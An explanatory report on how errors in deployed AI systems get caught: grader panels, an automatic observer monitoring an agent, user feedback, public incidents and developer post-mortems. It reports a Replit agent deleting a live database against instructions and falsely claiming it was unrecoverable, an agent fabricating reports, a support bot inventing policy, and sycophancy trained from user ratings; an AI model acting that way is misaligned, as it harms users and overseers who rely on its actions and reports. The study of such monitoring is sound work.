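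In a panel of nine models, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel.

Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = number of graders / [1 + (number of graders − 1) × average correlation between their errors]

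Nine graders with an average correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, five graders are worth about two, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6.

These figures probably overstate the problem for simpler questions. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But agreement between graders is still weaker evidence than it looks, because even when all nine gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9% of the time.

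A panel can still reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five model families showed some self-preference, but less than the individual models did. A second grader from another family may therefore be worth paying for if the first belongs to the same family as the chatbot. Any further money is probably better spent on expert labels, which can reveal errors that all the models share.

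### An automatic observer in live use

Benchmarks can't show what happens when a grader becomes part of a working system. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes one such system in detail. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a language model agent that regularly sends its user digests and analyses. In earlier incidents, the agent had turned internal faults into fluent false reports. It once received an error page and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" that didn't exist.

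Wu built an observer to read the agent's output every day. It uses five fixed rules, based on past incidents, to check for signs such as error codes in the text or the same filler sentence repeated several times. A model grader reads the document only if a rule flags something. The grader must quote its evidence word for word, and the software discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the document. If no quotations remain, the accusation is dropped.

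In tests on stored examples, the rules caught all six known failures and flagged none of four good documents. But they missed all four failures of a new kind, including an invented conference acceptance. The grader normally receives only what the rules have flagged. This costs nothing on days when nothing is flagged, but it seriously limits the whole design because the grader can't catch new kinds of failure that the rules miss.

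Wu also worked out how many of 24 past incidents the observer could possibly have caught. Three were fully detectable and five were partly detectable. The other 16 left no visible trace in the text the user received, so no grader that reads only that text could have found them.

People who build a detector have an interest in declaring it a success. Wu therefore wrote down in advance the conditions under which the observer could affect quality scores and send alerts, and the rules for analyzing what happened next. The observer first ran in shadow mode, where its verdicts had no effect. On its first day, it misclassified ordinary star ratings as repeated filler, an error that would have recurred daily across about ten sources. Wu fixed the rule, and the observer then flagged nothing for 26 days.

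After Wu gave the observer real influence in late July 2026, it flagged nothing in the 12 days of the planned study. Its precision was therefore undefined, and Wu reported it as undefined rather than claiming no false alarms. The model grader never ran in those 12 days, so the study is no evidence of how well the grader works. The observer had still flagged nothing by early October.

During that silence, the observer missed two errors that Wu noticed on August 18 while reading a routine nightly report. The agent had invented a credibility label for one source and rated a social media source too highly. Wu wrote a sixth rule based on these errors the same day.

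The observer also had ten silent failures of its own during the study. In one, it read only the first 2,000 characters of a healthy document and reported that the document was incomplete because the sample stopped in the middle of a word. For about two months, its automated tests added fictional failures to the real record of its results. It also twice reported that a working filter was failing.

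Two of the faults would have made the launch meaningless. Wu checked the switch that was supposed to give the observer real influence and found that it wasn't connected to anything. After the switch was repaired, the observer's verdicts affected the quality scores, according to the first day's reports. In fact, the verdicts had no effect because the software added them after preparing the scoring prompt.

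The observer's normal operation did not fully expose any of the ten errors, although one of its comments helped Wu trace the first. Wu found them by inspecting the code, checking the data before the launch and reading the observer's reports skeptically. In late September, another inspection revealed an eleventh error, which was that the observer had been reading only the last report from each source that ran more than once a day.

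## What do live monitoring and user feedback reveal?

A grader that reads only the finished answer misses any fault that leaves no sign in the text. Monitoring software also records how the system produced the answer, and a business can attach customers' reactions to that record. The combined record helps a team find the cause of an error once somebody has noticed it, but it is less useful for detecting errors, because many people who get a bad answer never say so.

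### What a monitoring product does

A trace of one of the shop chatbot's answers would include the passages the search returned and the time and cost of each step. LangChain's *Trace an LLM application tutorial*, which builds a support chatbot, recommends recording the whole process, including retrieval and the call to the model. A team can also tag each trace with the model's name to compare models on live traffic.

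Nobody can read every trace in a busy system, so these products filter and sample traces. In LangChain's product, a team can write a rule that sends human reviewers every trace with negative feedback, or 10% of all traces as a spot check. The team can also delay a rule until a conversation has been idle for a set time (ten minutes by default), so that reviewers see the whole exchange.

Software can score the sampled answers too, using a model grader or fixed rules. Langfuse's *What is LLM Observability and LLM Monitoring?* describes dashboards that chart these scores over time and alerts that notify the team when a score crosses a threshold. Microsoft's product scores a sample of live traffic and can also rerun a fixed test set on a schedule. If live scores fall while the test scores hold steady, customers may have started asking harder questions. If both fall, something in the system has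 probably changed.

The threshold for an alert has to allow for chance. Suppose the shop's grader scores 1,000 sampled answers a day and normally flags 8% of them. An alert that goes off when 10% of the day's answers are flagged would do so by chance on about one day in 100. Hourly checks would cover only about 42 answers each, and the same threshold would cause a false alert in roughly one hour out of four.

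Traces also expire, though LangChain's product lets a team pay to keep selected ones longer. If the shop deleted ordinary traces after 30 days, it would have no record of the chatbot's "60 days" answer when a cashier refused the coat on day 45.

### From a complaint to a test case

Suppose the customer whom the chatbot wrongly told that sale boots were refundable tries to return them. The shop refuses, and she complains.

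When a user reports a problem, staff first have to find the conversation. If she pressed a thumbs-down button, the software has already linked her rating to the conversation's trace through an ID number. If she phoned, staff have to search by her account or the time of the chat.

An engineer then opens the trace. The search returned ten passages, with the general refund policy at the top, but not the page about sale items. The chatbot's answer matches the passages it received, so rewording the prompt is unlikely to help. The engineer repeats the search with a longer list of results and finds the sale page in 14th place, so the cause is the search ranking.

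After adjusting the ranking, the team adds the customer's question to its offline test set, along with the correct answer and the page the search should return. It also adds a few rewordings of the question, such as "Can I send back the clearance sandals?", because the fix may work for only one wording. Then it reruns the whole set, since a change that moves the sale page up could push another important page down.

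*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this process at a financial platform whose chatbot chooses its answers from a list of prepared entries. In a sample of 309 questions, the search included the right entry in its top 50 results about 97% of the time, but the ranking step put it first only 56% of the time. The model picked the right entry in 81% of cases. Replacing the model with GPT-4o changed that 81% by less than one percentage point, so the team worked on the ranking instead.

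One customer had asked whether they could cancel a withdrawal that was still under review. The old ranking left the right entry out of the top ten, and the chatbot chose the wrong one. It chose the right entry when the new ranking placed it second.

On 200 conversations set aside for testing, the share that the chatbot handled correctly from start to finish rose from 86.5% to 88.5%, a gain of only four conversations that could be due to chance. It reached 92.5% when the team also trained the model on 117 examples from past failures. After launch, reviewers judged 89.5% of the new system's conversations accurate, compared with 79.0% for an older system, in samples of 1,508 each. Customers reached the two systems by different routes, so the new design may not explain the whole difference.

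User complaints can also help a model fix its errors. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers to difficult questions and asked models to improve the answers. A large model fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with simulated user feedback. A small model fixed 43% without feedback and 78% with it.

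Another strong model judged which version was better in cases where the large model had fixed the error only with feedback. It chose the corrected answer just 55% of the time. A grader that had been given the right correction did much better, and agreed closely with human reviewers on whether an answer was fixed (a kappa of 0.81). Teams checking a repair should therefore give their grader the correct answer and not just ask which version is better.

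Some complaints don't belong in a test set because they reflect one user's preference rather than a model's error. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected feedback from real conversations, a model classified only about 48% of it as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, a user might request a pasta recipe and then add that it should be vegan, which doesn't make the first recipe wrong.

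### Few people rate an answer

The investigation into the boots began with a complaint. Until then, the trace looked like thousands of others, and nothing in it showed that the answer was wrong. A grader, a fixed rule, an employee or the customer has to flag the answer as wrong.

Users rarely give feedback by pressing a rating button. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant used by Google's developers in *Reading Between the Lines*. Over nine weeks in 2025, 372 developers sent it about 36,000 messages. They rated about 200 of its replies, or 0.6%, and only 2% of conversations included a rating.

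At that rate, the shop would get about 60 ratings a day on 10,000 answers. If 200 of the answers are wrong, and customers rate wrong answers as often as right ones, about one wrong answer a day would get a rating. Unhappy customers may be more likely to respond, but even if they were ten times as likely, the shop would get ratings on only 12 of the 200 wrong answers.

Many people leave a rating at some point, though they may do so rarely. In a survey of 526 chatbot users reported in *Constraining Participation* (2024), 400 had used the thumbs buttons at least once, and 152 had written a comment.

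Few users rate answers, and the ratings they give are a poor guide to overall quality. About three-quarters of the ratings that users gave Anthropic's Claude in October and November 2024 were positive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyzes these ratings, warns that raters are self-selected and that the conversations they rate may differ from ordinary use. Changes in the ratings over time are more informative than the share that are positive.

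Praise can also be misleading. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that some users of one public site for comparing chatbots praised a model for going along with harmful requests. A business that counted all praise as a sign of success would reward this behavior.

### What people write and do instead

People also react in ways that don't involve a rating, but each reaction has an innocent explanation.

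| Signal | Possible error | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint or thumbs down | The answer was wrong | The answer was right but unwelcome |
| Rephrased question | The chatbot misunderstood | The customer wants something slightly different |
| Request for a human | The chatbot could not help | The customer prefers to talk to people |
| Conversation ends without a reply | The customer gave up | The customer got what they needed |
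| Employee edits a draft | The draft contained an error | The employee changed the tone |

Software can search customers' messages for some of these signals. Nam and colleagues used a model to classify the tone of developers' messages and found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of them, more than 13 times the share with ratings. Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. Conversations with a negative tone were about ten messages long, compared with four for neutral ones. But a developer can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one, so these signals measure satisfaction more directly than accuracy.

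Automated detection of user feedback is also unreliable. Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, mostly negative. They counted rephrased requests, corrections and requests for missing information as feedback. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 39% of its flags were wrong.

The measured rate depends heavily on the method. *WildFeedback* (2024) used a model to search 148,715 longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8%. Liu and colleagues took some of their conversations from the same collection.

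Newer models still struggle to detect a disappointing answer from the user's next message. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could do this in 107 conversations where users had reported which answers disappointed them. The paper measured average precision, which is roughly the share of flags that are right, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. Random flagging would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26%, and the best method, a small model trained for the task, scored about 33%.

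Some messages make sense only in context. For example, one user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, then replied "SHORTER". Several methods did better when they compared a message with the user's previous one, but the sample is too small to show which method is best.

Employees can give more detailed signals than customers. When the financial platform's chatbot passes a conversation to an employee, the employee sees its attempted answer and the entries it considered, and can mark the right entry. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which 40 support workers recorded whether they used the AI's draft, why, and what information it lacked, in more than 5,000 cases. Agreement with reviewers about missing information was higher when workers made their notes during the conversation (76.5%) than afterward (63.9%).

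A business can also use corrections to predict errors. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that suggests each step to a support worker, who accepts or corrects it. These responses train a second model to predict when a suggestion is reliable enough to carry out without the worker's approval. The system automated 45% of sessions. But workers may accept wrong suggestions, as the doctors did with faulty drafts, and the second model would then learn to classify them as reliable.

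### When the customer stops replying

Intercom sells a customer-service chatbot called Fin. Customers on its forum say Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the user confirms that the answer helped, or stops replying without asking for a human. Intercom charged $0.99 per resolution in 2025, so the count affects its revenue.

In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, forum user bosbeest (2025) disputed Fin's method for counting resolutions after Fin marked 16 of the business's 40 recent tickets as resolved. Intercom removes a resolution from the bill if the customer reopens the same conversation. But *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) points out that this misses a customer who reads the answer, decides it didn't help, and sends an email three days later.

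In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), another customer asked Intercom to report how often people make contact again after an assumed resolution. Intercom has marked the request as released. A repeat-contact rate is a better measure of whether a problem was resolved than silence, though some people come back with a new question and others never come back even if their problem remains.

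### Potts and Sudhof's invisible failures

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how often users fail to object to a bad answer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label a sample of 100,000 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The sample came from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations.

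| Label | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 37,443 | — |
| Invisible failure: the user did not react to the problem | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible failure: the user noticed and reacted | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some problems and missed others | 5,557 | 9% |

Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitor relying on overt signs of failure would catch just 12% of failures. Users also objected to something in the mixed cases, so a perfect detector of objections could find about 21% of failed conversations, but it would miss some of the errors in them.

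Three types of invisible failure were each more common than all the visible failures combined. In a "walkaway", the most common type, the user leaves without getting what they wanted. In a "silent mismatch", the AI gives a plausible answer to a different question. In a "confidence trap", the AI states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. The shop's "60 days" answer would be a confidence trap.

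Most of the rarer types can occur only in longer conversations. The AI may drift from the user's goal, repeat the same answer despite corrections, contradict itself without admitting it, or recover only partly from a mistake. Only ten conversations fit none of the types.

### How reliable is the 79%?

The share of failures that are invisible depends heavily on short conversations. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message, which left almost no opportunity to object. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. If all the visible and mixed failures came from longer conversations, then based on the published figures, about 36,000 of the 49,000 invisible failures came from single-message conversations.

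The walkaway label is especially uncertain. Satisfied users often leave without replying, so the label depends on the model classifying the last answer as inadequate. Intercom counts the same silence as a success. Neither assumption is reliable without other evidence of what the user needed.

The labeling method also makes the results look more certain than they are. Three models first tagged each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error or a frustrated user. Opus then assigned the final label from a summary of those tags, without reading the conversation. When GPT-5.4 assigned labels from the same summaries, it agreed with Opus 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.84. When both models read the conversations themselves, kappa fell to 0.62. Potts and Sudhof reviewed conversations by hand to develop the categories, but their agreement figures compare models with each other, not with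 people.

To see whether the results still apply, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 prompts from single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less likely than the original models to answer without asking for a needed clarification, but more likely to give users more than they asked for.

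Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that finding is weak because the original users never saw the new answers and so couldn't object to them. Opus also labeled its own answers, which may have made its failure rate look lower. The 41.7% figure is hard to reconcile with the main results, which imply a failure rate of about 57% for single-message conversations. The drop in the failure rate is large enough to be convincing, though the exact rates are doubtful.

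Both researchers work at Bigspin AI and present their categories as a tool for monitoring AI products, so they have some interest in showing that complaints are not enough. They have published their code and data, which lets others check the labels.

### What carries over to a business

A business shouldn't use 79% as an estimate of its own rate of hidden errors. People trying a free chatbot may not care much about a poor answer, whereas a customer who loses money has a reason to complain. Employees may also know enough to object to a wrong answer immediately. Potts and Sudhof found visible failures most over-represented in software development, where users can often test the answer.

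The shop's customers, by contrast, can't test an answer about the return period until they try to return something. A lack of complaints during the chat therefore shows very little about whether the answer was right, but the shop may learn more from its other records.

Suppose the shop links chats to customer accounts and finds that 3% of customers normally phone or email within a week of using the chatbot, but 9% of those who asked about sale items do. The team then has good reason to read the conversations about sale items. Refused returns, cancelled orders and unexpected refunds could point to other errors, though these appear late.

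Lost sales are harder to trace. If the chatbot wrongly tells someone that the shop doesn't deliver to their country, they will probably buy elsewhere without complaining. A review queue of complaints alone would miss this conversation, so the shop also needs to read a random sample of chats that led to no complaint. It could also check whether sales to people who ask about delivery change after it updates the chatbot, but prices and seasons affect sales too.

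## Who finds the errors that reach customers, clients and courts?

People outside a business often have to find the errors that its own checks miss. In the best-documented public cases, they were customers, academics or opposing lawyers.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's court filing

In April 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a New York bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion that contained invented citations and misquoted authorities. According to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*, the firm listed around three dozen errors over three pages, though some were clerical mistakes unrelated to AI.

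The firm already had rules meant to prevent this. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* quotes the letter that Andrew Dietderich, a partner, sent to the judge. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked who had finished them. In the training, the firm told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its policy prohibited them from using AI output without checking it independently.

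Sullivan & Cromwell's policy required lawyers to verify citations, and looking up each one would have exposed those that were invented. But the firm could more easily track who had finished the training than who had looked up each case. A second review missed the errors too. Boies Schiller Flexner, which represented companies on the other side, found them and told Sullivan & Cromwell. The case began in 2026, so the errors had gone uncorrected for less than four months. Sullivan & Cromwell then filed a corrected motion, reread everything else it had filed in the case and reported no further AI errors.

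Earlier in 2026, Boies Schiller's own lawyers had apologized to a judge in Washington state for failing to notice invented material that a lawyer at another firm on the same side had generated with AI. Different lawyers may have worked on the two cases, but people probably read an opponent's brief more suspiciously than a colleague's.

Even after someone points out an error, the correction can fail. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left in the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not sanction the firm.

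### A consultant's report, a support bot and a coding agent

The Australian government paid Deloitte Australia A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalizes welfare recipients. The report, which the government published in July 2025, cited academic works that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that a Deloitte report for the Australian government credited another Sydney academic with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media, the Associated Press reported. In October the government published a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI system, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. A library search for each reference would have caught the fake books and papers.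 Reading the report was a much weaker check, because most readers have no reason to suspect a plausible title.

Customers of the coding tool Cursor noticed its error much sooner. In April 2025, a software change began logging out people who switched between computers. When one of them emailed support, an AI bot replied that each subscription covered only one device, as a security measure. Cursor had no such policy. The customer posted the reply on Reddit, and others said they were canceling their subscriptions. According to Ars Technica, a Cursor employee corrected the bot's claim about three hours later. The company refunded the customer and began labeling AI replies to support emails.

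A grounding check against Cursor's written policies could have flagged the reply, since none of them would have supported it. The invented policy also made a real software fault look deliberate. If customers believed the bot, they had no reason to report the fault, so its answer could easily have hidden the problem.

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to build. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin found out within about a day and described the deletion in public posts. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but he restored it.

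Checking the agent's written replies would have been too late, because the command did its damage as soon as it ran. Ordinary access controls could have kept the agent away from the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

### The Air Canada precedent

In the best-known case of a chatbot misleading a customer, Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot in November 2022, after his grandmother died. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that the chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. But the airline did not give the discount retroactively, and it refused his claim.

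The answer from Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page on the airline's site that gave the correct rule. A check that compared the answer with that page should have found the contradiction. Moffatt discovered the error only when he tried to use the discount. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used misleading words. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

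| Incident | What could have stopped it | Who noticed | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026 | Looking up each citation | Opposing lawyers | Less than four months |
| Deloitte Australia, 2025 | Looking up each reference | An academic | Weeks after publication |
| Cursor, 2025 | Comparing the reply with company policy | Customers | Hours |
| Replit, 2025 | Blocking access to live data | The customer | About a day |
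| Air Canada, 2022 | Comparing the answer with the linked page | The customer | Up to three months |

Cursor's customers felt the effect of the supposed policy immediately, whereas Moffatt learned that the chatbot was wrong only after he applied for a refund. How quickly an error was discovered therefore depended partly on when someone tried to rely on the answer. None of these companies needed a better model to prevent its error. Except at Replit, the correct information already existed, and prevention required a person or a program to check the output against it.

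### Court cases since the summer of 2026

Similar errors still reach judges. A Delaware court itself discovered AI-generated authorities in a 2025 brief, and in November 2026 a magistrate judge there found that three lawyers had broken professional rules. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local lawyer on the case, took responsibility for the errors even though he had received the brief at the last minute. A reviewer who has no time to look anything up is unlikely to catch such errors.

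A senior crown prosecutor in England also cited a case that did not exist, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation for relying on it "unsatisfactory".

Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarizes another Guardian report, based on the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's search of published judgments. The search found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

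### How many court cases are there?

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches in Paris, maintains the most widely used list of such cases. He normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that someone relied on material an AI made up, though he also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The list covers invented quotations and misrepresented cases as well as fake citations.

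*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 cases of hallucinations in legal filings as of November 23, 2026, up from about 712 at the end of 2025. Courts often issue only a warning in these cases, and most of the people involved are not lawyers. Vaquill, which sells legal data, downloaded the researcher's list on October 12 and found 1,492 US entries, of which 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

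The pattern is similar in a separate UK collection. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classifies 64% of its 100 entries as involving people or companies without lawyers and 18% as involving lawyers. The collection includes suspected and disputed cases, so an entry doesn't prove that anyone used AI.

New cases may be declining. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the drop largely to better AI models and tools. He told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

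Some of the decline may come from delays in recording cases. If the quarterly figures cover the whole list, about 944 of its entries date from before 2026. The list held only about 712 at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases since then, and the counts for recent quarters may also grow. Courts also issue decisions months after the filings, as in Delaware, so a fall in decisions would reflect earlier behavior.

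Most of the law firms that get caught are small, according to Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, which covers US cases on Charlotin's list up to early October 2025. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, left out people representing themselves and looked up the size of each firm in the remaining 114 cases. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were lawyers practicing alone and another 39.5% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, for a total of 90%. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers.

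Lawyers at small firms aren't necessarily more careless. Small practices dominate the US legal profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, so they would account for many of the cases even if all lawyers made mistakes at the same rate. They may also handle different kinds of work. Comparing the risk would require the number of AI-assisted filings from firms of each size, which the list doesn't include.

### Opponents or judges?

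Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that opposing lawyers often point out fake cases and that judges sometimes find them. A reliable count is hard to find. Charlotin's list records the party, the tool, the type of error and the outcome, but not who noticed the error. Pfefferkorn's analysis of 114 cases includes errors found by opponents and by courts but does not separate them.

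Both opposing lawyers and judges have found such errors in court filings. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which opposing lawyers found 13 fake citations and invented quotations attributed to eight real cases. In another New York case, a magistrate judge found that five cases cited in a motion did not exist.

Opposing lawyers can miss fake citations too. According to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, opposing counsel in *Noland v. Land of the Free* learned of the fabrications only after the court demanded an explanation. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, the court asked lawyers to report such errors more diligently, because otherwise "the risk is too great that such errors will persist undetected".

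Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, point out that when the person filing a document doesn't check its citations, opponents, law clerks and judges have to. Proving that a case doesn't exist can take longer than finding one that does, because a failed search may only mean that the database is incomplete.

The researchers tested whether AI could take over some of this work, using 1,300 legal excerpts. Most came from real briefs, and the researchers had added errors to half of those. GPT-5, with access to search tools, caught 84.4% of the errors, but about 41% of its flags were right. Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding agent caught fewer errors (62.8%), but 76% of its flags were right. For both, a smaller share of flags would probably be right in real filings with fewer errors.

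Some false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup there could not find, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them. A large law firm can usually check such citations in a commercial database, but people without lawyers often can't, and they account for most of the US cases on Charlotin's list.

### Why legal errors come to light

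Lawyers are paid to find weaknesses in the other side's argument, and a fake case is an unusually damaging one. Barago (2026) argues in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* that lawyers should now check whether the authorities their opponents cite exist and support what the brief claims. A lawyer who finds a fake may also recover the cost of the search. A court in Illinois ordered a firm and one of its partners to pay a combined $59,500 to the firm that had found their fake citations. In October 2026, a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had found his fake citations (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

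Citations are also easier to check than most business output, because each one includes a case name, a court and usually a page number that anyone with the right database can look up. But GPT-5 caught only about half of the citations that pointed to the wrong page of a real case, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

A judge who finds a fake citation will often discuss it in a public ruling, which Charlotin can add to the list, but a company that discovers a false answer in its chatbot's records can fix it without telling anyone.

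Few of these conditions apply to the shop's chatbot. When a customer asks about returns, no lawyer reads the answer skeptically, and the customer usually can't see the shop's internal policy. The conversation is also private, so a business with few public complaints may be making as many mistakes as a law firm whose mistakes keep appearing in the news.

### What incident records leave out

Outsiders find a smaller share of errors than public incidents suggest. Suppose lawyers at one firm generate 100 fake citations in a year. Their colleagues catch 95 before filing, opponents and judges find four, and nobody notices the last. The public record would contain four errors, all found by outsiders. It would look the same if the lawyers had generated only five fake citations and their colleagues had caught none.

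In Microsoft's internal records, by contrast, automatic monitors rather than people reported most generative AI incidents. But these records cover failures of large online services, so they are weak evidence of how often a firm catches a false sentence in a draft.

The lists can't give an error rate either. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides about 955 documented US cases by the roughly 40 million court cases filed since the start of 2023, or about one in 41,000. Clio, which sells software to lawyers, warns that the 955 cases leave out fake citations nobody caught, and that the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI. For both reasons, the figure understates the risk in a filing written with AI.

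Growth in the lists is also hard to interpret. Entries increase when people submit more fake citations, but also when opponents check more carefully or judges write about the problem more often. Charlotin relies partly on referrals, so publicity can bring in cases that would previously have gone unrecorded. Social Science Space cautions that the details of Charlotin's data collection are not openly documented.

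### Who is responsible for what a chatbot says?

Air Canada argued in its defense that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

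The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Companies that provide general-purpose chatbots have won some later cases. *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (Cai, October 2026) describes a Chinese student who corrected a chatbot's false statement about a university campus. The chatbot generated a reply that defended the statement and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The student sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI is not a legal person, so the chatbot's promise did not bind the provider. The provider was liable only if it was at fault, and the court found no fault because the provider had warned users of the chatbot's limits and installed safeguards against hallucination. The student had also suffered no actual harm.

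In the US, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and ChatGPT carried warnings about errors. But a German court held Google liable in 2026 for false answers in its AI Overviews.

The facts of each case explain much of the difference between the Air Canada, Hangzhou and Georgia rulings. Moffatt lost money because he relied on Air Canada's description of its own policy. The student in the Hangzhou case lost nothing, and the journalist in the Georgia case did not believe what he read. A business whose support bot misstates its refund terms is in much the same position as Air Canada.

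That gives the business some reason to check, but compensation alone may not be enough. Suppose the shop's chatbot wrongly promises refunds to 100 customers, costing each of them $50. If three of them pursue the matter and win, the shop pays $150 for $5,000 of harm. A $1,000 check that prevents the error would be worthwhile for the customers as a group, but not for a shop that considers only its legal costs. The shop may worry more about losing customers, as Cursor probably did.

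Liability can even discourage a company from looking for errors. If its records show that it knew about a false answer and left it in place, a customer's lawyer could use them as evidence of carelessness. The Hangzhou ruling instead encourages companies to look, because a provider there could defend itself by pointing to its safeguards. But a court would struggle to judge whether such safeguards work, since even the company often doesn't know how many errors they miss.

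## Why did AI developers' own tests miss drops in quality?

OpenAI and Anthropic can spend far more on testing than most businesses that use their models, yet both have released changes that made their products worse and learned of the problem largely from users. They have published detailed post-mortems, or accounts of what went wrong, for three such cases. These cases matter to the shop because a chatbot built on a hosted model can get worse when the developer changes something the shop never sees.

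Each company investigated itself, so outsiders can't check most of what it reports about its internal tests. But neither had much to gain from inventing these failures.

### A more flattering ChatGPT

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. Its answers flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive acts.

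OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before the release. OpenAI ran offline evaluations of skills such as math, coding and chat. Experts talked to the model in what OpenAI calls vibe checks. Safety tests mostly covered direct harm that a malicious user could do. A small number of users then tried the new version in an A/B test. The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version.

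None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and its researchers were studying related problems. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether to trust the testers' impression or its quantitative test results, and it chose the test results.

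The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied on some of the same evidence as the training. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. It then used the same kind of ratings as part of the test. A model trained to get good ratings will tend to get them in a test too, whether or not its answers are good for the user.

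OpenAI believes the ratings and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, even though each change had looked beneficial by itself.

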